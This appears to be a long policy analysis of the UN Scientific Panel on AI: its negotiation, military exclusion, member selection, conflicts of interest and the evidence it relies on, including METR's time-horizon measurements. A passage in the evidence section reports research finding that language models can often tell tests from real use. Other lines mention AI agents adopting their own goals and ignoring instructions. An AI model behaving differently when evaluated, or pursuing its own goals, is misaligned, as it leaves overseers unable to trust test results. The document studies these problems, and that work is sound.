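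The number 40 and the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" are the same in all four texts. Both seem likely subjects of dispute, but the unchanged wording suggests that any dispute had ended by June.

The UN General Assembly's second revision listed geographic balance among the criteria for choosing members. The draft of 24 June moved it into the definition of the Panel and capped each nationality at two members. The draft of 17 July removed that cap and instead limited the number of members from the same organisation. The final text has both limits. Without the nationality cap, the few countries where most leading AI researchers work could have taken many more of the seats.

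Both June drafts told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The July draft dropped this clause, and the final text restored it. Oweke writes in his Council on Foreign Relations article that developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The developing countries got the nominations clause, but the Panel has no governing body of states.

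Negotiators rewrote paragraph 8 repeatedly, and those changes may matter more for the Panel's influence. They considered a chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, then a separate resolution, then a negotiated declaration. They settled on consultations on common understandings, so no decision depends on the Panel's report.

### What the military exclusion removes

In the second revision, the preamble only recalled that the Global Digital Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The 24 June draft stated that the resolution itself did not cover military AI, and from 17 July the exclusion also applied to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026), Russia's representative insisted that the Panel's work stay purely non-military. Bengio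 confirmed that the Panel had left out military applications.

The exclusion clearly rules out autonomous weapons, AI that selects targets, and AI in the command of nuclear forces. It also rules out parts of subjects that the Panel does cover, such as cyberattacks. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel could still examine cyberattacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. A model can find the same software flaw for a criminal gang or an army, but the Panel may assess only the gang's use of it.

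Chemical and biological weapons raise the same difficulty. The Panel can study whether a chatbot helps a beginner to make a pathogen, but not how much AI would help a state's weapons programme. A state programme would have the laboratories and trained staff that beginners lack, so it might gain more from the same advice. A health ministry that relied on the Panel alone would learn about only part of the biological risk.

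The Assembly did not define "military", so some cases are unclear. Hackers working for an intelligence service may attack a hospital, and armed forces may use an ordinary commercial model. The Panel could deal with many such cases by assessing what a model can do and not who might use it. Military rivalry would be harder to handle, because it gives governments a reason to hurry AI development, and that pressure also affects how carefully companies build civilian systems.

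Consensus probably required the exclusion, and a panel that the major military powers refused to accept would have been less useful. But the Panel should state beside each affected finding what it has left out, since readers may otherwise take the omission as a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

### Testing the non-prescriptive rule

The rule against prescribing policy is easy to apply to some sentences. For example, "Chatbots make more mistakes in many African languages than in English" matters a great deal to policy, but it is a finding because even a government with no plans to act on it can accept it as true.

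The statement "Governments should require independent tests of powerful models before release" is advice. A government might accept all the evidence about such tests and still object because it thinks the delay would cost too much.

Many sentences mix factual claims with value judgments. According to the United Nations (2026) press release for the *Preliminary Report*, the Panel warns that current safeguards "cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". Researchers can measure part of this by tracking how long attackers take to get around each new safeguard, and whether that time is shrinking as models improve. But the warning also assumes that safeguards ought to keep pace, and most readers will take it as a call for stronger rules.

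Experts can check a sentence by asking whether a government with different goals could reject it without disputing any evidence. If so, they can report the measurement and leave out the verdict, or state the goal: "A government that wants independent evidence before a model's release cannot rely on developers' own tests." That statement still supports a policy, but only for governments that share the goal.

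At the June briefing, the co-chairs did not always keep scientific assessment separate from calls for action. Bengio said that the Panel made no recommendations because it would otherwise quickly become politicised. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, agreed that policy was the governments' job, but she had also told governments that the window to act was open and asked them to act.

Governments also disagree about the rule, though they adopted it by consensus. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China repeated the request in its own name. India aligned itself with the bloc's statement but then urged the Panel to avoid "policy prescription". Switzerland took a similar view to India's.

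The request is reasonable from a country with few AI specialists. Unlike a large ministry, a small one may have nobody who can turn a finding about model testing into a draft law. The Panel can help without giving advice, by setting out several policies and the evidence on how well each has worked. Ressa mentioned a possible thematic brief on the effectiveness of AI governance instruments, which could do this.

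### The rules that governments left out

The resolution gives almost no guidance on how the 40 members should reach a conclusion. Oweke points out that it does not even set a process for deciding the Panel's rules of procedure. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states adopts rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, decision-making, and how experts prepare reports and governments approve them. The states negotiating over the UN Panel could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text.

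The vagueness had the clear benefit of avoiding a plenary, which might have spent the Panel's first year on procedure and would have given governments a channel of influence that many of them opposed. But it also left open who would run the secretariat. According to Oweke, member states did not want to entrust it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which they saw as one of several UN bodies competing over AI. Yet in paragraph 10 they asked only for "appropriate" support from across the UN system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* names that office and its head as coordinators of the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies.

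The *FAQ* also states that members must disclose their interests and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. The co-chairs gave a much fuller account in person at the June briefing.

According to them, members ranked seven working groups by preference and chose where to contribute. Each group had a volunteer facilitator with no extra say over the content, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. At the end, each member could approve the report or refuse, and the report would record any refusal. No single member could block the report, and nobody refused to approve it.

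These are sensible arrangements, but the members were still devising some of them at a retreat in Madrid in April, less than three months before the deadline. In his spoken account, Bengio described including points on which a "sufficient majority" agreed, but he gave no number. Tucker and colleagues found no explanation in the *Preliminary Report* of how the Panel had chosen and ranked its topics, or of how it settled the content when members disagreed. One of those colleagues, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism comes partly from a supporter of the idea.

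Lack of time only partly excuses the omission. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out principles and procedures for the Safety Report in February 2024, three months before the interim edition appeared, including the principle that the process should be open and publicly known. A single government wrote those rules, and the UN could hardly do the same, but the Panel's members do not need any government's permission to publish their own. They do not appear to have published a full set so far. Without one, a government that dislikes a finding can allege that the process was unfair, and the Panel has no published rule to cite in reply.

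## Choosing the experts and protecting their independence

A government that dislikes a finding can attack the authors as easily as the procedure. It may ask who chose them, who employs them, who pays for their work and what they have said in public. A panel can have good answers to some of these questions and poor answers to others.

### Three ways to choose authors

The two AI bodies and the IPCC fill their seats differently:

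| | Who proposes people | Who decides | What the method guards against | What it lets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Panel** | Anyone may apply, and governments may nominate | The Secretary-General picks 40 names and the General Assembly votes on them | Governments sending only loyal experts | Unexplained choices by UN officials |
| **Safety Report** | The chair | The chair picks the writers; governments name an advisory panel | Bargaining over seats | The chair's own circle and outlook |
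| **IPCC** | Governments and observer organisations | A bureau of experts whom governments elect | Governments disowning authors they had no part in choosing | Nomination lists that omit a government's critics |

The UN's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. That is about 65 applications for each seat. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

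Scientists could apply without their government's help, even if they were at odds with it. But the *FAQ* lists only general criteria, such as expertise and balance by region and gender, and does not explain how officials weighed them. That made it easier for the United States to call the selection "nontransparent". UN employees, whom the Assembly had barred from sitting on the Panel, screened the applicants, and one of the three reviewing offices now coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

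The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. Only the United States, China and Germany reached the limit of two members per nationality. The limit does not depend on where members work. Joëlle Barral, for example, counts towards France's total, but The Stack describes her as a senior director of research at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

The Safety Report's method is simpler. The British government appointed Bengio as chair, and he chose the writers. This avoids months of negotiation over seats, but a chair will think first of people whose work he knows and respects. The government nominees can point out what the writers have missed, and they are a varied group. An early list in ArnoldIT's *An International AI Panel* (2024) includes Canada's chief science adviser and a computer scientist from the University of São Paulo.

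### Independence from governments and from the UN

The UN Panel is fairly independent of governments. All members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, according to the United Nations *Preliminary Report*, and no government can edit their text.

However, the promise does not change who pays the experts' salaries. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists government among the members' backgrounds, and a scientist at a state university may also hesitate to embarrass the state. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The Panel as a whole also has some reason to be cautious, because the governments it informs may decide in 2027 whether it continues.

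Independence from the UN is harder to judge. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the *Preliminary Report*, and they answered to the Panel on matters of substance. The report also credits nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO and the human rights office, but gives no similar reporting line for them. Several of these bodies have their own AI programmes, so the Panel should explain what the rapporteurs did.

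### The IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) requires candidates to disclose their interests but does not specify who will judge the disclosures or what will happen to a member with a serious conflict.

The IPCC worked for more than twenty years without a common policy on conflicts of interest. It adopted one in May 2011 on the recommendation of the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies that had reviewed its work, and added a disclosure form and procedures that November (IPCC, 2011). The policy covers the IPCC's leaders, the authors responsible for content, the editors who oversee the review of drafts, and the technical staff.

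The current version of the form, which the IPCC (2024) last amended in Sofia, covers current interests that are significant and relevant. It includes questions about paid work, research funding, investments, patents, expert testimony for companies, seats on the boards of advocacy groups, and who pays for the person's IPCC travel. Past interests do not count, and people may leave out broadly diversified funds they do not control. Everyone must report changes each year.

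A bureau within the IPCC reviews each author's conflict-of-interest form before the author starts work. A separate committee reviews the forms of the IPCC's leaders, takes difficult cases and hears appeals. The IPCC (2016) described this committee as thirteen elected leaders and two legal experts, but nobody may judge their own case.

People with a conflict of interest can often resolve it by selling the asset or staying out of the relevant discussions. A candidate for the leadership who cannot resolve a conflict cannot stand. An author who cannot resolve one may continue only if their contribution is unique and the IPCC can keep the conflict from affecting the report. The committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for allowing it.

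Apart from those exceptions, the forms stay confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. Outsiders therefore have to trust a committee made up mostly of the IPCC's own leaders.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, cite organizations that are more open about their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations from individual members in the Panel's *Preliminary Report*. They want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a standing committee with rules on recusal.

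Publishing experts' declarations of interests might deter some good candidates who value their privacy. The Panel could reduce that risk by publishing the source and type of each interest but not the amount. It needs openness more than the IPCC does because it has not announced a committee that outsiders could trust to read the declarations for them.

The IPCC also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias, which it defines as a strongly held point of view. A scientist who believes coal plants should close has a bias, while one who owns shares in a wind-power company has a conflict of interest. The IPCC manages bias by putting people with different views on the same team. IPBES adopted the same distinction.

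### Members who work for AI companies

Oweke reported in June 2026 for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Most of the governments that negotiated the Panel's terms wanted to protect it from these companies. Oweke doubts this is possible and notes that some of the firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

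The figure of four excludes smaller companies, shareholdings, consulting and research grants. Juho Kim, for instance, co-founded the company SkillBench. Without published declarations, nobody outside the UN can say how many members have a financial link to the industry.

Four people cannot outvote 36, but small working groups shape much of a report's content, and a specialist's claims may go unchallenged there. The *Preliminary Report*'s leading example of a scientific benefit is AlphaFold, which Barral's employer developed. Nothing suggests that she influenced the choice, and almost any panel would have cited AlphaFold. But readers cannot tell whether she helped write that passage, which a short note on recusals would have made clear.

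Some campaigners would exclude everyone with such ties. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter about a different panel set up under the EU's AI Act, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that AI companies have invested heavily in capturing academia. It concludes that a panel can stay impartial only by avoiding all conflicts of interest.

If the ICCL is right about academia, though, its rule would exclude many professors as well as company staff. Few of the remaining candidates would have worked on the most capable models. People who have done that work know things that are rarely published in journals, such as which training methods are in use now and why a safeguard failed. Former employees could supply some of this knowledge, but it goes out of date quickly, and they may still own hard-to-sell shares in a private company.

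The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal. The InterAcademy Council suggested considering how far authors would be reviewing their own work or their employer's, according to an IPCC (2011) background paper. On that basis, a Google employee would not work on any finding about Google's models.

That rule is too narrow for AI, because a few companies compete directly with one another. The Panel's first thematic brief was about an incident at OpenAI, and an employee of a rival might benefit from harsh findings. But if industry members had to stay out of every passage about their employer or its competitors, they could write little about general-purpose AI.

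Including some industry experts on writing teams would keep more of their knowledge in the assessment. The Oxford submission to the UN negotiations, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, proposed a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with industry ties, and companies would have a separate advisory council.

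Four of the UN Panel's members, one in ten, work for big technology companies. That share is below the Oxford plan's limit for a working group, but the plan would not have allowed them to be full members who approve the final report.

The Panel could come close to that plan without removing anyone. Industry members could explain how systems work and correct factual errors, while members without industry ties write the judgments on risk and safeguards. The resolution also lets the Panel consult outside experts informally, so it can question company scientists without making them members.

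### Who pays

The Panel has no budget of its own and relies partly on donations. Donors' names must be public, but the resolution does not bar AI companies from donating.

The *Preliminary Report* names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology-sector wealth. The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its work without them. The report does not give the amounts, separate money from help in kind, or state any conditions attached to the support. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether donors have captured the Panel, though Tucker and colleagues stress that the missing details are not evidence that they have.

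On 25 September 2026, the British outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation by Ahmed (2026). Ahmed reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". No other outlet appears to have independently confirmed the findings.

If the report is right, it is a good reason for fuller disclosure but does not show that money changed any finding. Under the IPCC's definition, a tie is a potential conflict if it could lead a reasonable person to question someone's objectivity. How serious the conflict is depends on details such as whether a member's salary comes from the donor and whether the donor would lose money if the Panel criticised a company. The official list of donors does not include these details, since it covers gifts to the Panel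 but not grants to members' institutions.

Donors do not always get friendly treatment. Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network, and it published criticism of the Panel by Salvaggio and by Tucker and colleagues.

Tucker and colleagues propose a common fund, so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. This would be an improvement, though a donor whose departure would end the fund would still have influence. Regular UN funding would be safer, but governments would have to agree to provide it, and so far they have declined.

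### A co-chair who campaigns

Bengio's public campaigning became much more intense in the autumn of 2026. In an interview carried by The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, posted on 23 September, he argued that governments should license frontier AI and require liability insurance. These are policy recommendations, which the Panel he co-chairs is not allowed to make.

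On 8 October, Bengio (2026) went further in an open letter published by the news site Transformer, telling staff who truly prioritise safety that it was time to leave frontier AI companies. He also wrote that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", which is a value judgment rather than a finding and, taken literally, would justify any precaution, whatever its drawbacks.

Bengio's defenders can point out that the IPCC treats a sincere belief as a bias, not a conflict of interest. Most people who know a subject well have opinions about it, and readers can allow for those opinions more easily when they are public. Bengio also writes that he played down such warnings for years because he did not want to believe his life's work could do harm. If that is right, he reached his present view against his own interests.

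The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published days after the interview, also suggests that the other members can restrain him. In it, the Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty about one as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The press release was less restrained and included the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

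The main argument against him concerns his role as co-chair. One biased author among forty is easy to balance, but a co-chair presents the findings to governments and helps decide what gets attention. When the InterAcademy Council reviewed the IPCC in 2010, it warned that the body's leaders would damage its credibility by advocating policies. A government that rejects licensing now has an excuse to reject the Panel's evidence too.

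Critics already see Bengio's influence in the text. Salvaggio argues that Bengio's concern with human extinction shaped the Panel's definition of AI, and Tucker and colleagues note that the report's priorities mirror the research agendas of some prominent members. Neither critique shows that the other members would have written something different. The report's main findings also include AI's damage to a shared sense of reality, the subject Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, is best known for. Both topics would probably appear in any broad report on AI.

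His appeal to company staff creates a more practical problem because it covers Google DeepMind, where a fellow Panel member works. He has in effect asked her to resign from her job, and members from industry may reasonably wonder whether he will judge their evidence fairly.

Bengio's position at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI, looks more like a potential conflict of interest under the IPCC's rules than his campaigning does. Those rules define a conflict to include interests that could give an organisation an unfair advantage. On 16 September, Canada and Germany, the latter also a donor to the Panel, awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. Five days later, the Panel warned in its brief that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, which is the problem LawZero exists to solve. In his October letter, Bengio cited the government funding,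 mentioned a plan to raise billions more and told company staff that LawZero and similar groups needed "people like you".

This does not mean he holds his views for money. LawZero has no shareholders, and the UN openly lists his post there. But findings that alarm governments about existing AI systems could help LawZero raise funds and recruit, and an IPCC bureau or committee would want to discuss that with him.

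Bengio should stay on the Panel, since few people understand the subject better. There is a stronger case for limiting his role as co-chair than for removing him. He also chairs the Safety Report, so governments that distrust him have no other international assessment of AI to turn to. A member with no public position on loss of control could oversee that part of the next report, and Bengio could stay out of any assessment of LawZero's approach. The Panel's members elected their co-chairs and could ask for these limits.

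## Gathering evidence when companies hold much of it

Even a fully independent panel can assess only the evidence it can get, and the companies under assessment hold much of the best evidence on AI. According to the United Nations *Preliminary Report*, 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. The company that trains a model also decides who may look inside it, keeps the records of how people use it, and can test it before anyone else.

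A researcher who doubts a developer's account of an unreleased model usually has nothing to compare it with. Climate scientists rarely have this problem, because no company controls access to the atmosphere. If they doubt a temperature record, they can compare it with data from satellites, ocean buoys and other countries' weather stations.

AI models also change within months, and developers withdraw old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which revised the group's main measure of AI progress, re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models tested before, partly because some were no longer public. Outsiders cannot repeat the original tests on the withdrawn models. Testers also struggle to keep up with new releases. In 2026, METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as recent models without an estimate.

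Peer review is slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI, so many important results first appear as preprints, blog posts or company reports. Companies choose which of their own results to publish. A company that ran ten studies of its product could release only the three most favorable, and an assessor might never learn of the other seven. Companies also choose what to measure, which is partly why the figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on AI's share in research were hard to compare.

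### How test results mislead

A test stops measuring ability if a model has already seen the answers. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, consists of real bugs from public software projects, and the fixes are public too. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the written description of each bug and asked which file needed fixing. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark. The difference suggests that the models partly remembered the material. Testers now often keep their questions private, but then other scientists cannot check whether the questions are any good.

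Other tests have become too easy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the United Nations report puts the best models at around 95%, up from 36% in 2023. The test has only 198 questions, so a score near 95% has a margin of error of about three points either way. Two models that score 94% and 96% could be equally good, or one could be far better at harder work. Replacement tests soon become too easy as well. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

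*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell a test from real use. Models read 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. An assessor who sees only the test score cannot know whether the model behaves the same way with customers. Monitoring models after release could help assessors check, but developers hold most of that data as well. Assessors could also look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but the UN Panel says that for closed models, outsiders would need deeper access than they usually get.

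An AI agent's test results depend on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages the steps of its work. METR ran five models on the same tasks in two setups and compared their time horizons, the length of task at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. Between the first setup and the second, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, though that difference could easily be chance. A score therefore describes a model and a scaffold together, and a developer that has tuned its own scaffold may report a higher score than an outside tester can reproduce.

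Most tests also come from rich, English-speaking settings. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of questions from a widely used test of general knowledge and found that 85% of those requiring knowledge of geography were about North America or Europe. Translating that test into Swahili would not make it a test of what people in Kenya need to know. Safety results have the same weakness. The UN Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. It adds that safeguards may not suit local patterns of use, for example when a scam in East Africa uses mobile money and a local language.

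### Tracing one number to its source

The United Nations report cites one study for its claim that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The research behind such figures comes from METR, a non-profit, and the Safety Report uses it too. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox, who helped write the Safety Report, calls METR's chart a key reference for the report. A mistake by METR could therefore appear in both international assessments.

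*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

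The team then timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they worked on the tasks. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

Next, each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. If *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted chance of success is:

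*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. For an agent with a two-hour horizon and an *s* of 1, the curve predicts an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks. In practice, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

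The researchers calculated the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That 3,300-fold increase is nearly twelve doublings in 74 months, or about one every six months. The line through all the leading models gives a doubling time of 207 days, just under seven months. When the researchers recalculated it 10,000 times with resampled tasks and attempts, 95% of the results fell between 166 and 240 days.

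The "seven months" figure describes the whole period from 2019 to early 2025, while the "four" matches faster estimates for recent models only. A chart in the UN Panel's own report shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months after it. "Four to seven months" therefore covers two periods in which the rate seems to have differed, although it looks like a margin of error around a single rate. A minister who took the middle of the range as today's pace would probably underestimate that pace.

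METR's figures had also changed before the Panel published its report. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, removed some faulty ones and recalculated. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. The estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, just under three months, which is outside the Panel's range but based on few models. Much of the revision came from the change of tasks. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

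### How far to trust the trend

The horizon of any single model is much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly reached the upper limit of what the test could measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and few were hard enough. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

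The trend is steadier because many errors affect all models alike. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

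An error that grows with the length of the task is more worrying, because it would change the slope. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more, and the rest were estimates. ErnestScribbler also points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time, and has asked for the data to check. These doubts apply most to the newest models, whose results are the evidence that progress has sped up.

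Even if the doubling time is correct, ability may not be improving steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as they get longer. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an agent than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

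The tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work hard. They are self-contained, a computer can score them, and they rarely involve other people. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. The performance of AI agents fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take someone who knows the project 7 to 24 minutes.

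Agents also did worse on messier tasks, although they improved at a similar pace on them. Naam compared horizons projected from benchmarks with horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google. The gap was smaller when the comparison used the same models for both, but the projected horizons were still 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR tried to fill some of these gaps in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. The update also includes more open-ended work, on which the models did badly. According to Newsroom America's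 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Both news reports also say that METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, but its headline figure was seven months. Assessors who relied on the press would have missed most of the apparent acceleration, because the old and new rates would have looked almost the same.

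An assessment could defend this wording:

METR measures the length of self-contained software tasks that leading AI agents complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and roughly every three to four months in estimates that start in 2023 or 2024. Estimates of task length for the newest models could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and the tasks agents have managed in real work at AI companies are much shorter.

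It is longer than the Panel's version, but it tells a reader what METR measured and which period each rate covers.

### Getting better evidence

Neither AI body can compel a company to hand anything over. Resolution 79/325 gives the UN Panel no such power, and the Safety Report has no legal basis at all. They can still use parts of five remedies:

| Remedy | What it adds | What the AI bodies can use today |
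|---|---|---|
| **Rules on unreviewed sources** | Shows which findings depend on weak or self-interested sources | Both can write their own |
| **Government testing institutes** | Tests by people with no product to sell | Published results |
| **Legal disclosure duties** | Information that companies cannot simply withhold | Whatever the law makes public |
| **Incident databases** | Evidence of harm in ordinary use | All public entries |
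| **Access for outside researchers** | An independent look at internal evidence | Published findings, often with redactions |

The IPCC has the most developed rules on sources, which it tightened in 2011 after relying on an unreviewed report led to an error about Himalayan glaciers. Authors give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use other material, such as company and government reports, if they assess its quality themselves and make it available to reviewers. They may not use blogs, social media or personal communications as sources.

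Copying those rules for AI would be a mistake, because they would exclude ErnestScribbler's post, which includes code that lets anyone check it, and could admit a polished company report whose data nobody outside can see. It would be better to judge evidence by whether an outsider can check the result, who paid for the work, and whether anyone without a stake has reproduced it. Assessors should also keep dated copies of web pages, because the figures change. METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026, and a report that had copied the February numbers would have needed correcting too.

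The January 2025 edition of the Safety Report used an asterisk in its reference list to mark work published by AI companies and preprints with mostly company authors. The UN Panel does not appear to have published any rule on sources, and it could adopt this useful practice in its next report without anyone's permission.

Government institutes can run tests that few academics could afford, sometimes before a model is released. They also help make results comparable. The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect, the free testing software that METR adopted in January 2026. The institute also helps run the Safety Report's secretariat, which gives the report's writers easy access to testing specialists. The UN Panel has no institute of its own and describes the institutions for independent assessment as "embryonic". Assessors also cannot cite results that an institute has promised to keep secret.

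Legal duties would help more if they were more specific. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examines the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, all of which call for developers to assess serious risks but largely leave the method open. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which methods qualify. Two companies could therefore both comply and still produce reports that can't be compared.

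Some of the most useful information also goes only to officials. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state of California, but the public is due to get only an anonymised yearly summary. Bengio and colleagues say that most risk management outside such laws is voluntary. They counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A framework describes how a company plans to manage risk, but it is not evidence that the company followed the plan or that the plan worked.

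Both AI bodies can already use incident databases, such as those of the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These databases can show that a kind of harm has happened at least once, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because they contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and nobody knows how many uses of AI went without incident. If the number of entries doubles, there could be twice as much harm or just twice as many journalists covering the subject. Harm in a country with little press coverage may not appear at all.

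Giving outside researchers access is probably the most valuable remedy. METR's study of Anthropic produced evidence about AI research that no public benchmark could supply, and METR has also investigated how the agents behaved in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. But companies choose whether to grant this access, and they can redact the results, as Anthropic did.

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which a company reveals more to some readers than to others. The public might get a summary, for example, while a few trusted reviewers see the full data and state whether it supports the conclusions. An international assessment could supply some of those reviewers, though members who work for a rival company could not take part. Many governments would also not accept findings based on evidence they could not see.

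For now, the Safety Report has better informal access to companies than the UN Panel. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition, so its writers can at least ask them for missing data. The UN Panel may consult outside experts and has members at some of these firms. Both bodies could send every leading developer the same short list of questions each year, such as how often its agents ignore instructions in real use, and publish the answers along with the names of companies that refused to answer.

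## Stating how sure the experts are and recording dissent

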